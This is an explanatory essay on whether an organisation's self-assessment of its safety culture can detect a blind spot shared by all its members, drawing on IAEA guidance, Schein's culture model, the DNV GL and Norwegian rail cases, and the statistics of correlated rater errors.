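# Can an organisation assess its own safety culture when its members share a blind spot?

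## What is safety culture, and what is a shared blind spot?

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, values and habits that determine how much attention safety gets in an organisation. The idea came out of the nuclear industry and spread to aviation, offshore oil and hospitals, where regulators and industry bodies often expect organisations to know what their safety culture is like. One common way to find out is self-assessment, in which the organisation's own members plan the exercise, question and observe their colleagues, and interpret the results. Self-assessment is a sensible way to collect problems that some members already know about, but it is much less clear that it can find a mistake that all of them share.

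### Where the term came from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts who advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), first used the phrase "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. The group expanded on the idea in 1988, but still didn't make clear what it meant or how to assess it. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that puts safety first, so that safety issues at a nuclear plant "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

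The last phrase makes the right amount of attention depend on the size of the danger, so a plant with a safety meeting every morning can still fall short if the meetings cover minor injuries and nobody discusses the reactor. To assess their own culture, members therefore have to know how significant an issue is before they can judge whether it gets enough attention. If they underrate a danger, the attention it gets will seem about right to them.

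The IAEA experts anticipated part of this. They expected everyone in the industry to respond to their description of a good safety culture with "But this is what we do already". Because attitudes are hard to observe, the experts described the tangible signs that good attitudes should produce and added a long list of questions for organisations to ask themselves.

More than 51 rival definitions have appeared since, according to Ellis, Falkland and colleagues (2023) in *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare*. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, favours "the way we do things around here", while the IAEA, in *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016), warns against reducing culture to that phrase. The IAEA's objection seems right, because anyone can watch what people do, but a culture also includes their reasons, which are harder to find out.

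### Culture and climate

Safety climate is what members say about safety at one moment, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Mosher and Simpson, of Iowa State University, trace the first formal definition to Zohar's 1980 study of 20 Israeli factories. According to the National Academies' *Safety Culture*, a chapter in a 2016 US report on offshore oil and gas, workers base their answers on what managers put first when production and safety conflict. If managers ignore safety problems whenever the schedule is tight, workers conclude that safety is a low priority, regardless of the written policy.

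So a climate survey does carry information, but it records perceptions on a particular day, which is why HSE calls it a "snapshot". Ellis and colleagues report at least 220 different surveys of safety culture or safety climate across industries. They note that many researchers use the two terms interchangeably, and they themselves use "safety culture" for both. An organisation that announces a strong safety culture after a good survey may well have measured only its climate.

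### Three layers, and one pair of safety glasses

Edgar Schein, a management scholar at MIT, gave the best-known account of what underlies the climate. In *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, Schein (1984) defined an organisation's culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops while coping with its problems. The group considers these assumptions valid because they have worked well enough, and teaches them to newcomers as "the correct way to perceive, think, and feel".

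Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, divided culture into three layers by how visible they are to an observer. Artefacts are what a visitor can see and hear, such as buildings, clothing, organisation charts and everyday behaviour. Schein also counts climate as an artefact, because the deeper assumptions produce it. The next layer is espoused values, which are what members say they believe in and may or may not act on. The deepest layer is basic assumptions, which are beliefs that members take so much for granted that they rarely state or question them.

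*National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (Schein, 2014), a paper for an IAEA meeting, describes a case that illustrates all three. Crews working in manholes in New York were supposed to wear safety glasses, and on a hot day they didn't. The rule and the unworn glasses are artefacts. A visitor to the manhole could see that the crews weren't wearing their glasses but not why, and might put it down to carelessness. The espoused value is that workers should protect their eyes, which the crews could presumably have stated.

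To reach the deeper layer, Schein recommends three questions that a consultant colleague asks groups of workers: What are the important rules for this work? Is it ever OK to break them, and when? Why is it OK in that situation? He thinks the third question is the one that reaches that layer. The manhole crew answered that the glasses steamed up and they could not see what they were doing.

Schein stops there, but the answer seems to rest on a belief the crew took for granted, that the people on the spot can tell when a rule does more harm than good. That belief may be correct, since a worker who cannot see is also in danger. It counts as a basic assumption because the crew would hardly have thought of it as a belief.

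Such beliefs usually start as somebody's proposal, open to argument. If the group acts on the proposal and it keeps working, Schein writes, members tend to forget that they were ever unsure. In most of working life this is ordinary learning, but it is a bad way to learn about safety because accidents are rare. The National Academies chapter points out that feedback about safety is patchy and indirect, and that people struggle to know which mistakes they could have made but didn't. If the true chance of an eye injury without glasses is one in a thousand per shift, a crew will get through a hundred shifts unhurt about nine times out of ten, and will come to believe that the glasses are optional.

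### Why members struggle to report an assumption

Members of a group seldom notice a basic assumption because almost all of them hold it. According to Schein, they find behaviour based on any other premise inconceivable, and they dismiss a person who does not share the assumption as a "foreigner" or as "crazy". Questioning the assumption also makes them anxious, and they would rather distort what they see to fit it. In Schein's example, a manager who believes that workers are lazy sees someone sitting quietly at a desk and concludes that the person is loafing. A manager with a kinder view of workers would conclude that the person is thinking. An assessor who shared the first manager's belief would record "loafing" as an observation.

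A mistaken assumption is harder to correct when everyone in a group shares it. Someone who holds it alone tends to find out that others don't, and can then correct it, whereas people who all hold it reassure one another. Schein described a boss and a subordinate from different cultures who kept misreading each other, and thought that "probably only a third party or some cross-cultural experiences" could help bring their assumptions to the surface.

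He thought insiders could still work out their own assumptions, preferably in a group interview where someone asks them unusual questions. Questionnaires are weaker here. Ellis and colleagues note that questionnaires tend to pick up superficial artefacts and beliefs and miss the assumptions underneath. This is probably because the people who write the items can't ask about a belief they have never noticed. For example, a survey writer would easily think to ask whether a worker wears safety glasses, but would be less likely to ask whether a crew's sense of danger is any good.

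### Unseen, untransmitted, unspoken

A shared blind spot is a danger or weakness that every member of a group fails to see because they share an assumption. The sociologist Barry Turner, who wrote *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), thought that every organisation has something like this. Bills, Costello and Cattani (2023), in *Barry Turner*, quote him as saying that an organisation gets a minimum of coordination by having everyone who makes decisions "neglect the same kinds of consideration". This is useful most of the time, because if everybody in a company reconsidered everything, they would never finish a job. But trouble can build up in the neglected area. Pidgeon and O'Leary (2000), in *Man-made disasters*, describe accidents that grow out of hidden errors at odds with the culture's assumptions.

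The definition has to include the shared assumption because some dangers are invisible to everyone, inside the organisation and out. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) uses the 1988 fuselage failure of Aloha Airlines Flight 243 to argue that certain accidents, which he calls "epistemic accidents", cannot be foreseen even in principle. With a blind spot, someone who did not share the assumption could have seen the danger.

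Two other conditions look just like a blind spot from outside, because the safety manager gets the same calm report in all three cases. In the manhole example, suppose that somebody will one day lose an eye from working without glasses. If nobody in the crew or the office has ever thought this could happen, the danger is unseen. If the crew worries about it but the person who buys the glasses never hears that they steam up, the danger is untransmitted. If the crew keeps quiet because admitting the problem means admitting to breaking the rule, the danger is unspoken.

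In his classification of how organisations miss warning signs, Turner separated events that people overlook because of rigid beliefs from events that they overlook because information is hard to handle in a complex situation. Chernobyl had some of the second kind. According to Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, nobody had made the operating organisation aware of the reactor characteristics that made running at low power so hazardous.

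Morrison and Milliken, in *Sounds of Silence*, interviewed MBA students who also held jobs, and 85 percent of them had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. They also cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. The MBA students were not a random sample, and neither figure is specific to dangerous industries, but power stations and oil rigs probably have this problem too. Morrison and Milliken add that top managers may mistake the silence for consensus and success.

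The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An anonymous questionnaire can bring out what people are afraid to say, and better reporting lines can carry knowledge to whoever needs it. Neither helps much with a danger that members don't see, because they have nothing to report. Strictly speaking, the manhole crew did not have a blind spot about the glasses, because they knew the glasses steamed up and said so once somebody asked. Schein remarks that union members often pay lip service to management's safety programmes while keeping their own view of what is safe, which sounds more like silence than a blind spot.

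### Who counts as "every member"?

Calling something a shared blind spot is a strong claim, because it means everyone missed it. Large organisations are rarely that uniform. The IAEA's 2016 guidance takes it as given that any group of significant size contains subcultures, smaller groups with their own assumptions.

Schein finds at least three subcultures in every organisation. Executives attend mostly to finances, engineers try to design the human factor out of the process, and operators cope with the surprises that still occur. He quotes an executive who wanted "the world's best and cost effective safety program" and, in Schein's view, did not realise that his real concern was cost. A member of an electric company's crew told him that one person might manage a job that two used to do, but could not do it as safely. Schein doubts that one can attribute a single set of safety assumptions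 to a whole organisation, and on this evidence his doubt is reasonable.

Survey research suggests the same. The National Academies chapter cites a study of British offshore workers whose views of safety varied with age, occupation, seniority, shift and past experience of accidents. It also reports a consistent finding that senior executives rate the safety culture higher than middle managers and front-line staff do. HSE warns that a common mistake is to examine only the staff below the manager who commissioned the work. Such an assessment may therefore leave out the people with the most favourable view of the culture.

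So the assumption that every member shares a blind spot needs testing group by group. Subcultures make a blind spot easier to find, since a belief that all the operators share may seem odd to an engineer. But they can also spread it beyond the organisation, because engineers at different companies often trained together. *Much ado about safety culture* (2006) quotes the advisory group's later update on Chernobyl, which found deficient safety culture "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations" as well as at the plant. If part of that deficiency was a shared assumption, the regulator may have held it too.

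In a self-assessment, the members who answer the questions, the colleagues who collect the answers and the managers who interpret them may all hold the mistaken assumption that the assessment needs to find. The assessment can then repeat the mistake even if everyone involved is honest, thorough and unafraid to speak up. The IAEA acknowledges "biases naturally present in any culture that examines itself" and advises organisations to get outside support for their first self-assessments.

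## How does an organisation assess its own safety culture?

The IAEA's 2016 guidance sets out a self-assessment in nine steps. It is mainly for nuclear facilities, but regulators, suppliers and other high-risk organisations can also use it. An organisation typically carries out the full procedure every two or three years and takes smaller snapshots in between.

### The team and the nine steps

A typical team has 8 to 12 members from every level and function. It should include operators, maintenance workers, engineers, administrators, long-term contractors and senior managers, along with at least one specialist in safety culture. The IAEA wants people who think in different ways and who don't feel compelled to pursue an issue of their own. The second criterion is sensible protection against personal agendas, but it doesn't protect against an assumption that all the members share.

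The guidance includes a safeguard at every step. It does not identify where a shared assumption could affect the assessment, but the most likely places are not hard to work out.

| Step | What happens | How a shared assumption could get in | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare the organisation | Senior managers set the scope and choose the team | They leave out a group that they all think has nothing to do with safety | Managers consider headquarters, suppliers and contractors, and involve the unions |
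| 2. Prepare the team | Members learn the methods | Everyone on the team belongs to the culture they are about to study | Independent assessors join for the first several rounds |
| 3. Plan | The team chooses methods and topics | Nobody asks about a danger that nobody has noticed | Several methods cover the same topics separately |
| 4. Pre-launch | Managers explain the purpose to staff | Staff learn what managers count as "safety" and talk only about that | Managers present the exercise as learning, not as an audit |
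| 5. Conduct | The team collects evidence | Observers don't write down what looks normal to them | Observers record facts without judging them |
| 6. Analyse | The team describes the culture, then compares it with a norm | The team reads an ambiguous answer the way any colleague would | Reviewers look for themes separately, and the norm comes from outside |
| 7. Summarise | The team leader writes a report | An odd result fits no theme, so the team drops it | The report template has a section for anomalies and contradictions |
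| 8. Communicate | The team discusses the findings with managers, then with everyone | Managers explain away a surprise | The team asks for feedback as a "reality check" |
| 9. Act | The organisation draws up a plan | The plan relies on the habits that caused the problem | The groups affected help to write it, and a follow-up comes 6 to 18 months later |

Most of these safeguards protect against haste, fear or one person's bias. Only the independent assessors and the outside norm reliably bring in a view from beyond the organisation. The other safeguards work much less well when members see things the same way.

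### Five ways of collecting evidence

The team reads documents, sends out questionnaires, watches people at work, and holds focus groups and interviews. The IAEA insists on several methods because each has its own weakness, and it wants the team to analyse the results from each separately before combining them.

A questionnaire reaches everybody and lets them answer anonymously. The IAEA recommends a professionally tested one, such as its own, which also means somebody outside the plant wrote the questions. The agency is wary of results when fewer than 70 percent of people respond, and it tells teams never to report questionnaire results without other supporting evidence.

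Documents can supply that evidence. In one of the IAEA's examples, staff give their plant 6.7 out of 7 for following procedures, while the plant's investigators keep finding that workers hadn't followed them before past incidents. Almost all the staff seem to share the same mistaken view, and the team can discover this from the plant's own files. This is the strongest argument that self-assessment can catch a shared mistake, but it depends on the investigators having noticed what their colleagues missed.

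Observation is difficult for insiders because people tend to notice whatever belongs to their own speciality. The IAEA also warns that internal observers "are influenced by local norms" when they have no outsider to compare notes with. It advises observers to describe what they see before judging it. If a manager dismisses a safety concern in a meeting, the observer should ask what prompted the dismissal, whether the others in the room accepted it, whether it happens often and whether it affects later decisions, rather than simply recording it as bad behaviour. This advice helps only if the observer notices the dismissal, and in a plant where every manager brushes off such concerns, an insider could easily mistake it for efficient chairing.

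Focus groups usually have 8 to 12 people, and the facilitator listens for what they avoid as well as what they discuss. For interviews, the IAEA suggests about 20 that follow a loose list of topics and 15 with almost no list. It prefers the second kind, in which the interviewer starts with something like "Tell me about a normal working day" and bases the next questions on the answer. The interviewee can then bring up something nobody on the team had thought of.

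An interviewer from inside the plant already knows its stories and may accept a shared belief as fact. The IAEA says that external interviewers have an advantage here, although insiders find it easier to build rapport.

### From a survey question to a finding at Plant X

The IAEA illustrates how the evidence comes together with a self-assessment at a nuclear plant it calls Plant X. The plant appears to be invented, so the example shows how the procedure should work but is not evidence that it does. The team consists of two behavioural scientists and representatives from operations, maintenance, engineering, and health and safety. Among other things, they examine whether people at the plant share what they know.

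Plant X has well-written programmes for learning from past events and for reducing human error, each with somebody in charge. But neither programme has procedures for putting it into practice, and the safety training does not use the plant's own experience or injury figures.

In the questionnaire, staff rate the statement "It is common to share operational knowledge" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Managers agree significantly more than the electrical and mechanical maintenance crews do, and workers under 25 agree less than their older colleagues. The analyst immediately thinks that older staff keep knowledge to themselves to protect their jobs, but before writing this down, realises that younger staff may not have learned whom to ask. The analyst records the result without an opinion.

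That restraint is central to the method, but the example does not keep to it. Maintenance and engineering staff have average scores between 4.7 and 5.3 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 5 is "somewhat agree", so on average they mildly agreed that people share key information. The assessor lists the opposite, a general consensus that people do not commonly share it. The writers may have had the managers' higher scores in mind, or they may already have known what the example would conclude. The misreading appears in a list of supposedly plain facts, in the phase when the team is not yet meant to interpret anything, and the IAEA's own reviewers did not correct it.

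The other methods add detail. When a facilitator asks one focus group how the plant handled a past event, the participants talk about contractors working at a manager's home, fall silent, and then turn to an event at a different plant. Several suggest that trips to learn from other plants are for "special people". The vice-president worries most about mistakes caused by "poor knowledge transfer" and a lack of cooperation between experienced and new staff. Some of the evidence is more favourable. The plant manager opens a training session by describing a recent near miss, and a junior mechanic describes how grateful the same manager was to hear promptly about a costly mistake.

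The team sorts all this into themes, first within each method and then across methods, and deliberately looks for data that contradict its hunches. Only when the description is finished does it turn to the normative framework, a written account of what a good safety culture should look like. The IAEA's version has five characteristics:

- safety is a clearly recognised value
- leadership for safety is clear
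- accountability for safety is clear
- safety is integrated into all activities
- safety is learning driven

Assessors who start with an idea of what a safety culture should be are more likely to get a distorted view of what it is.

Under "safety is learning driven", the team finds that Plant X does not consistently support the development of junior staff, and that its people see little value in the formal learning programmes. The team traces the second problem to a basic assumption that expertise and experience are enough to keep the plant safe. Nobody at the plant had stated this belief, and the procedure is meant to uncover such assumptions. The team overreaches a little in saying that some junior staff report being left out when others share key information, since no junior worker says this in the evidence that the IAEA prints. The findings also omit the near-miss story.

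The questionnaire was useful here because people disagreed. Managers and crews gave different answers, as did younger and older workers, so the team knew what to investigate. If everyone had answered 6, knowledge sharing would have looked like one of the plant's strengths, and the team could have found reason to doubt that only in the documents and conversations.

The framework is a partial safeguard because the plant did not write it, but plant staff still decide whether their plant meets it. The framework also changes with industry opinion. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*, a later Harmonised Safety Culture Model sets out "current international expectations". If the whole industry shared a blind spot, its experts could easily leave the same gap in the framework.

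### Why recommend it at all?

The IAEA recommends self-assessment, although it warns about bias. Its main reason is that insiders know the organisation, its people and its processes, and tend to take more responsibility for improving things because they belong there. They also retain what they learn and can keep monitoring the culture, which an occasional visitor can't. The agency thinks careful interpretation can identify a culture's blind spots, but it also wants peer reviews and independent assessments to provide other perspectives.

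In a theoretical annex, the IAEA adds that a self-assessment is valuable for what it contributes to the organisation's development and is not supposed to establish a "final truth" about the culture. By that standard, a self-assessment could miss a serious blind spot and still succeed if it got people talking and led to improvements elsewhere. The standard is reasonable for a learning exercise, but it makes the result a weak basis for assuring a regulator or the public that the safety culture is strong.

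### Maturity ladders

Managers often want a shorter answer than a list of themes. A maturity ladder provides one by ranking safety cultures in stages. The psychologist Patrick Hudson developed the best-known version, which has five stages, from the sociologist Ron Westrum's work. In a "pathological" organisation people care mainly about not getting caught, and in a "reactive" one they act after accidents. A "calculative" organisation relies on its management systems, a "proactive" one looks for problems before they cause harm, and in a "generative" one safety is part of how everybody works.

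A ladder is valid only if, at a minimum, different assessors place the same organisation on the same rung, and organisations on higher rungs have fewer serious accidents or at least control their dangers better. There is little evidence on either point. The IAEA accepts that an assessment can give some indication of a safety programme's maturity, but says the results cannot be turned into a performance index and warns against using them as a report card.

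People who believe they actively look for hidden dangers will place their organisation near the top of the ladder, even if a blind spot means they are looking in the wrong places.

### DNV GL assesses itself

DNV GL, a company that certifies ships and advises the oil, gas and energy industries, assessed its own safety culture on a five-level ladder in 2015 after a series of "undesirable events". *Can a company really measure its own Safety Culture?* (Perry, Hannevik and Grøndahl, 2016), written by three of its employees, describes the assessment. DNV GL sells safety culture assessments to other companies, so it had a commercial interest in its own competence. It also had more relevant expertise than almost any other company, which makes this close to a best case for self-assessment.

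The project team wrote its own description of a world-class safety culture, drawing on internal and external research. The description had seven dimensions, such as competence and collaboration, each with five levels. An outside firm ran the survey so that no colleague or manager would see anyone's answers, and 72 percent of employees responded, more than 10,000 people. The team also invited 269 people to be interviewed, but only 54 took part. Perry and colleagues attribute this to absences and discomfort with speaking English, but they acknowledge that some employees may have been reluctant to talk openly to a colleague.

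The team held its interviews in the regions with the highest and lowest survey scores in two business areas. This is a good way to find out why regions differ, but a blind spot shared by the whole company would not make any region stand out. Perry and colleagues also advise companies to base their interview questions on the survey findings and always use a structured set, whereas the IAEA wants as few structured interviews as possible. DNV GL's approach stops people from drifting into general grievances, but the interviewers will probably miss any topic that the survey writers overlooked.

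In May 2015 the team met for a one-day workshop and discussed each dimension until everyone agreed on a level. According to the IAEA's annex, however, accepting only the interpretations everyone shares can make the results trivial, and differing views can lead to new insights.

Four psychology students from the University of Oslo worked on the DNV GL project and did many of the interviews. One consultant remarked that the students, who were not DNV GL employees, reached different conclusions from the rest of the team. This was attributed to their greater distance from the organisation. The consultant's remark is probably the most important observation in the paper, but Perry and colleagues give it only two sentences and do not say what the students concluded or whether it changed any of the ratings. It suggests that an organisation's rung on any maturity ladder may depend on who does the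 rating.

Afterwards, almost everyone on the team thought that a company could measure its own safety culture objectively, given competent people and a sound method. Some said that senior managers had asked for honesty and that reporting weak areas felt like doing them a favour. Another member said that "of course" being employees had influenced their conclusions. Perry (2016) introduced the team's favourable verdict with the words "perhaps unsurprisingly" in *Can a company really measure its own safety culture?*, a short summary for the company's website. She added that self-assessment would be hard in a company of fewer than 50 people, where news spreads too easily for answers to stay confidential.

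The team seems to have been sincere, and it took real precautions, but that doesn't show its assessment was right. Perry and colleagues report no independent assessment to compare with their own, and they don't say whether the undesirable events stopped.

### When questionnaires and interviews disagree

An earlier project allows a comparison of methods, although it was not a self-assessment. In 2009 Norway's rail safety regulator authorised the Norwegian National Rail Administration, which managed the country's railway infrastructure, on condition that it improve its safety management and culture. The administration hired DNV, as DNV GL was then called, to assess its safety culture in 2010 and again in 2011. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2012), by one of DNV's consultants, reports questionnaire response rates of 74 percent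 and then nearly 80 percent, and more than 200 interviews over the two rounds.

In both years, employees rated their organisation highly for reporting problems on the questionnaires. In the interviews, they said they reported faulty equipment and incidents involving outside organisations, but not their own mistakes or those of colleagues. They thought reporting a colleague was bad practice and feared the consequences. An assessor with only the questionnaire would have recorded a healthy reporting culture. Careless design probably doesn't explain this difference, because according to Rolfsen the questionnaires met the usual scientific requirements for reliability and validity.

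The staff knew about those mistakes but didn't talk about them. Another discrepancy looks more like a shared assumption. Managers gave significantly higher scores on questions that contained the word "safety" than on questions about safety management that didn't. When DNV showed them the results, a typical response was that the word set off their "organisational reflexes". The questions also differed in subject, so the word may not explain the whole gap, but the interviews fit the same pattern. One person could not imagine that the railway was unsafe with so many rules and procedures. Another, asked what would cause Norway's next big rail accident, answered, "Must be something induced by nature."

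DNV concluded that most people in the organisation thought of safety as something they had, thanks to rules and barriers, rather than something they had to keep working at. As the first round of interviews was ending, a simple misunderstanding sent empty freight wagons rolling out of control from a shunting yard in Oslo down to the port, and three people died. DNV delivered its report some months later, so hindsight may have sharpened its conclusion, but Rolfsen writes that the team formed its hypothesis very early in the study.

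Outsiders had to find the pattern, but the managers could explain it themselves once they saw the figures. This fits Schein's view that insiders can work out their own assumptions if somebody asks them unusual questions. A self-assessment team could easily use the same technique by asking about a practice with and without the word "safety", even if it didn't already suspect a blind spot.

The assumption persisted after it was found. The railway responded with one-day safety workshops for all employees and a push for more incident reports. When DNV returned in 2011, Rolfsen found that these measures had much the same organisational weaknesses they were meant to fix. He advised the railway to get better at understanding the assumptions behind its everyday practice before trying anything more specific.

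## Why can agreement among members not rule out a shared error?

DNV GL's self-assessment relied on a large survey and a consensus within the team, and both protect against some mistakes. One employee answers in a bad mood, another misreads the question, and a third has an unusually good supervisor, but over thousands of answers these effects mostly cancel out. A mistake that everyone makes in the same direction remains, and simple algebra shows why nobody can find it by studying the answers.

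### Three parts of a rating

Suppose a plant asks its employees how well it controls its most serious hazards, from 1 (very badly) to 5 (very well). Each employee's rating has three parts:

x = T + B + e

Here x is the number the employee chooses, and T is the true level, the rating that a fully informed person would give. B is the shared error, the part of the mistake that is the same for everyone at the plant. It can come from a mistaken assumption or from something duller, such as a local habit of avoiding the low end of any scale. The last part, e, is the individual error, which is positive for some employees and negative for others and averages zero over the workforce. (If it didn't, the remainder would belong in B.)

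When n employees answer, their average rating is T + B plus the average of their individual errors. The typical size of that average error is σ/√n, where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the individual errors, roughly how far one person's rating strays from the group's average. Quadrupling the number of respondents therefore halves the typical average error, but T and B stay the same however many people answer.

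In an invented example, the true level is 2.5, the shared error is +1.2, the individual spread σ is 0.6 and 400 employees respond. Their average is 2.5 + 1.2 = 3.7, which would result if 150 of them answered 3, 220 answered 4 and 30 answered 5. The uncertainty in the average is 0.6/√400 = 0.03, so the usual 95 percent interval, 1.96 times that on either side, runs from about 3.64 to 3.76. The interval is narrow, but the true level is more than a full point below it, and no employee chose 2. If 40,000 people had answered in the same proportions, the interval would have been ten times narrower and still centred on 3.7.

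The safety manager sees only the 3.7, which gives one equation, T + B = 3.7, with two unknowns. A plant with a true level of 3.7 and no shared error would produce the same 400 answers, and so would one with a true level of 4.5 and a shared error of −0.8. A second survey question adds another equation but also two more unknowns, its own true level and its own shared error. Repeating the survey next year doesn't help if people still hold the assumption, and interviews may not help if it also shapes what people say in them. Techniques such as factor analysis can't detect B because they look for patterns in how respondents differ, and B is the same for everyone.

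Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses a similar model for panels that judge job applicants and research papers, and further divides the lasting errors into those common to all evaluators, those shared by the members of a panel, and those particular to each person. At a plant, these would be roughly the assumptions of the whole industry, the plant and the individual. Averaging over the plant's employees removes only the individual part.

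### How many opinions are 400 answers worth?

Another way to describe the problem is to ask how many independent raters would be as informative as the group. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with related errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If the errors of any two raters have the same correlation ρ (rho), which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always move together, the effective number of independent raters is:

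n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 400 employees and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 400/120.7, or about 3.3. As the group grows, this number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 400 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the first ten people provide most of the information that a group of any size could. Arbuzov considers twelve evaluators whose similar training gives their biases a correlation of 0.9. Together they remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, while the chance variation in their average falls to 0.29 of one person's. As a result, "the panel grows more confident and stays almost as biased as one member". Twelve is also the upper end of the IAEA's recommended size for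 a self-assessment team.

Here ρ is the correlation between people's errors, measured from the truth, not between their answers. The shared error B is one fixed number at a single plant, so the correlation makes sense only across many plants (or many questions), each with its own shared error. If τ (tau) is the typical size of those shared errors, then ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²). With σ at 0.6, a correlation of 0.3 means that shared errors are typically about 0.4 of a point. An analyst who allowed for errors of that size would report an interval from about 2.9 to 4.5 instead of 3.64 to 3.76, and would still miss the true 2.5. If shared errors were typically 1.2 points, ρ would be 0.8, the 400 employees would provide only as much information as about 1.25 independent raters, and the interval would cover nearly the whole scale.

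Nobody can calculate ρ from the survey, because measuring the employees' errors requires the true value, which the survey doesn't contain. The analyst can only measure how far each answer lies from the average of 3.7, and around that average the answers scatter as if the employees were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) could calculate ρ for a panel of nine AI judges only because each question came with a reference answer from 100 people. That panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. The 0.3 above is therefore an assumption that shows how quickly extra respondents lose their value, and it isn't an estimate for any real plant.

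A group can still reach the right answer when its members' errors are correlated. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on how groups solve problems, proves that the majority in a large enough group still gets a yes-or-no question right as long as what the voters share never gives them less than an even chance of being right. Suppose 401 employees vote on whether the plant has a serious uncontrolled hazard. If a shared assumption leaves each of them with a 60 percent chance of voting correctly, and they otherwise vote independently, the majority will be right more than 99.99 percent of the time. If it leaves them with a 40 percent chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. A shared blind spot is an extreme version of the 40 percent case, since by definition every member misses the danger.

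### What the agreement index measures

Researchers often check how much a group's members agree before reporting the group's average. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, wants a formal check of agreement before anyone says that a group shares a safety climate. The measures he recommends include r_wg, an index of agreement within a group.

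James, Demaree and Wolf (1983), in *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias*, explain how it works. The index compares the variance of the actual ratings (their average squared distance from the mean) with the variance to expect if everyone ticked boxes at random. With A options on the scale, the random variance is (A² − 1)/12, which is 2 for a five-point scale. If s² is the actual variance, then:

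r_wg = 1 − s²/2

The index is 1 if everyone gives the same rating and about 0 if people answer at random. At the invented plant, s² is 0.6², or 0.36, so r_wg is 1 − 0.36/2 = 0.82. Researchers commonly accept anything above 0.70, so this looks excellent. But B is not in the formula, because adding 1.2 to everyone's rating doesn't change the differences between ratings. A shared error can even raise the index if it pushes people towards the top of the scale, where their answers have less room to vary.

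James and colleagues knew that agreement could reflect a shared error. The earlier version of the method allowed only for random error and defined the "true score" as the average rating in the population of judges, so any error all the judges shared became part of the true score. They give the example of a group whose members all prefer answers that sound good. The members' ratings cluster at the attractive end of the scale, and the index counts this clustering as agreement about the thing they were rating. Employees with a blind spot differ from this group because they give their honest opinion, but their shared error affects the index in the same way.

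They proposed replacing the 2 in the formula with the smaller variance that bias alone would produce. They calculated this variance as 1.34 for a slight tendency to give high ratings, 0.90 for a moderate one and 0.44 for a strong one. The same 400 answers from the invented plant then give an r_wg of 0.73, 0.60 or 0.18. So the agreement ranges from good to negligible, depending on how much bias the analyst assumes.

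James and colleagues generally advise against choosing the amount of bias from the shape of the answers, because ratings may cluster at the high end when the thing being rated deserves it. They suggest looking for other evidence, such as objective indicators or the judgements of independent observers, and accept that no method completely separates true scores from bias. Even choosing exactly the right amount of bias would not correct the assessment, because it would lower the index but leave the average at 3.7.

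Few researchers seem to have made the correction. Meyer, Mumford and colleagues, in *Selecting Null Distributions When Calculating rwg*, found that researchers had relied largely on the version that allows only for chance, partly because they lacked guidance on when to expect which bias. Demaree, Wolf and James (1993), in *rwg*, rederived the index as a measure of agreement. That description is fair, and it is a good reason not to use a high r_wg as evidence that the members are right.

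### Competence inferred from agreement

Another method, now known as cultural consensus theory, goes further and uses agreement to work out who is knowledgeable and which answers are correct. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed it in *Culture as Consensus* for anthropologists, who often question people about subjects for which they have no answer key.

The theory gives each informant a competence D, the probability that the informant knows the answer to a question and doesn't have to guess. Two informants give the same answer if both know it, or if one or both of them guess and happen to match. When a question has L possible answers, the chance of a match between informants 1 and 2 is:

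M = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

For true-or-false questions L is 2, and this simplifies to D₁D₂ = 2M − 1. The anthropologist finds M by counting the matches. If each pair among three informants agrees on 82 percent of the questions, each product is 0.64 and everyone's competence is 0.8. With three or more informants, there are enough pairs to estimate each person's competence separately. The method then gives more weight to the more competent informants when calculating the most probable answer to each question.

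This works well when the assumptions hold. Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge and estimated each student's competence without using the answer key. The estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the students' actual scores, adjusted for guessing. The method also recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. The exception was the statement that Burton was the star of *Spartacus*, which most of the students believed, although the star was Kirk Douglas. Romney and colleagues write that "we can never guard against such errors completely".

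The method depends on two main assumptions: that the same correct answers apply to everyone, and that informants agree only because each of them knows some of those answers. A shared blind spot breaks the second assumption because it gives people another reason to agree. If every informant in the example held the opposite belief on every question, they would still match one another on 82 percent of the questions. The equation contains only the product of two competences, and the product of two negative numbers is positive, so the calculation would still give everyone a competence of 0.8. The theory avoids this by assuming that nobody has negative competence. Romney and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly when informants "know" incorrect answers.

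An employee who matches the others on only half of the true-or-false questions gets a competence score of 0, so the method ignores that employee's answers. If the questions were about hazards and only this employee understood those hazards, the method would rate the best-informed person at the plant as the least competent.

The method's assumptions can be checked, but the check detects disagreement. If the answers come from a single culture, one underlying factor should account for most of the pattern of matches between informants. When informants in a Guatemalan town classified 27 diseases as needing hot or cold remedies, their answers failed this test, and Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants had no coherent set of beliefs on the subject. The classification of the same diseases as contagious or not passed easily. The average competence was 0.82, and the method assigned more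 than 99.99 percent confidence to every answer it inferred.

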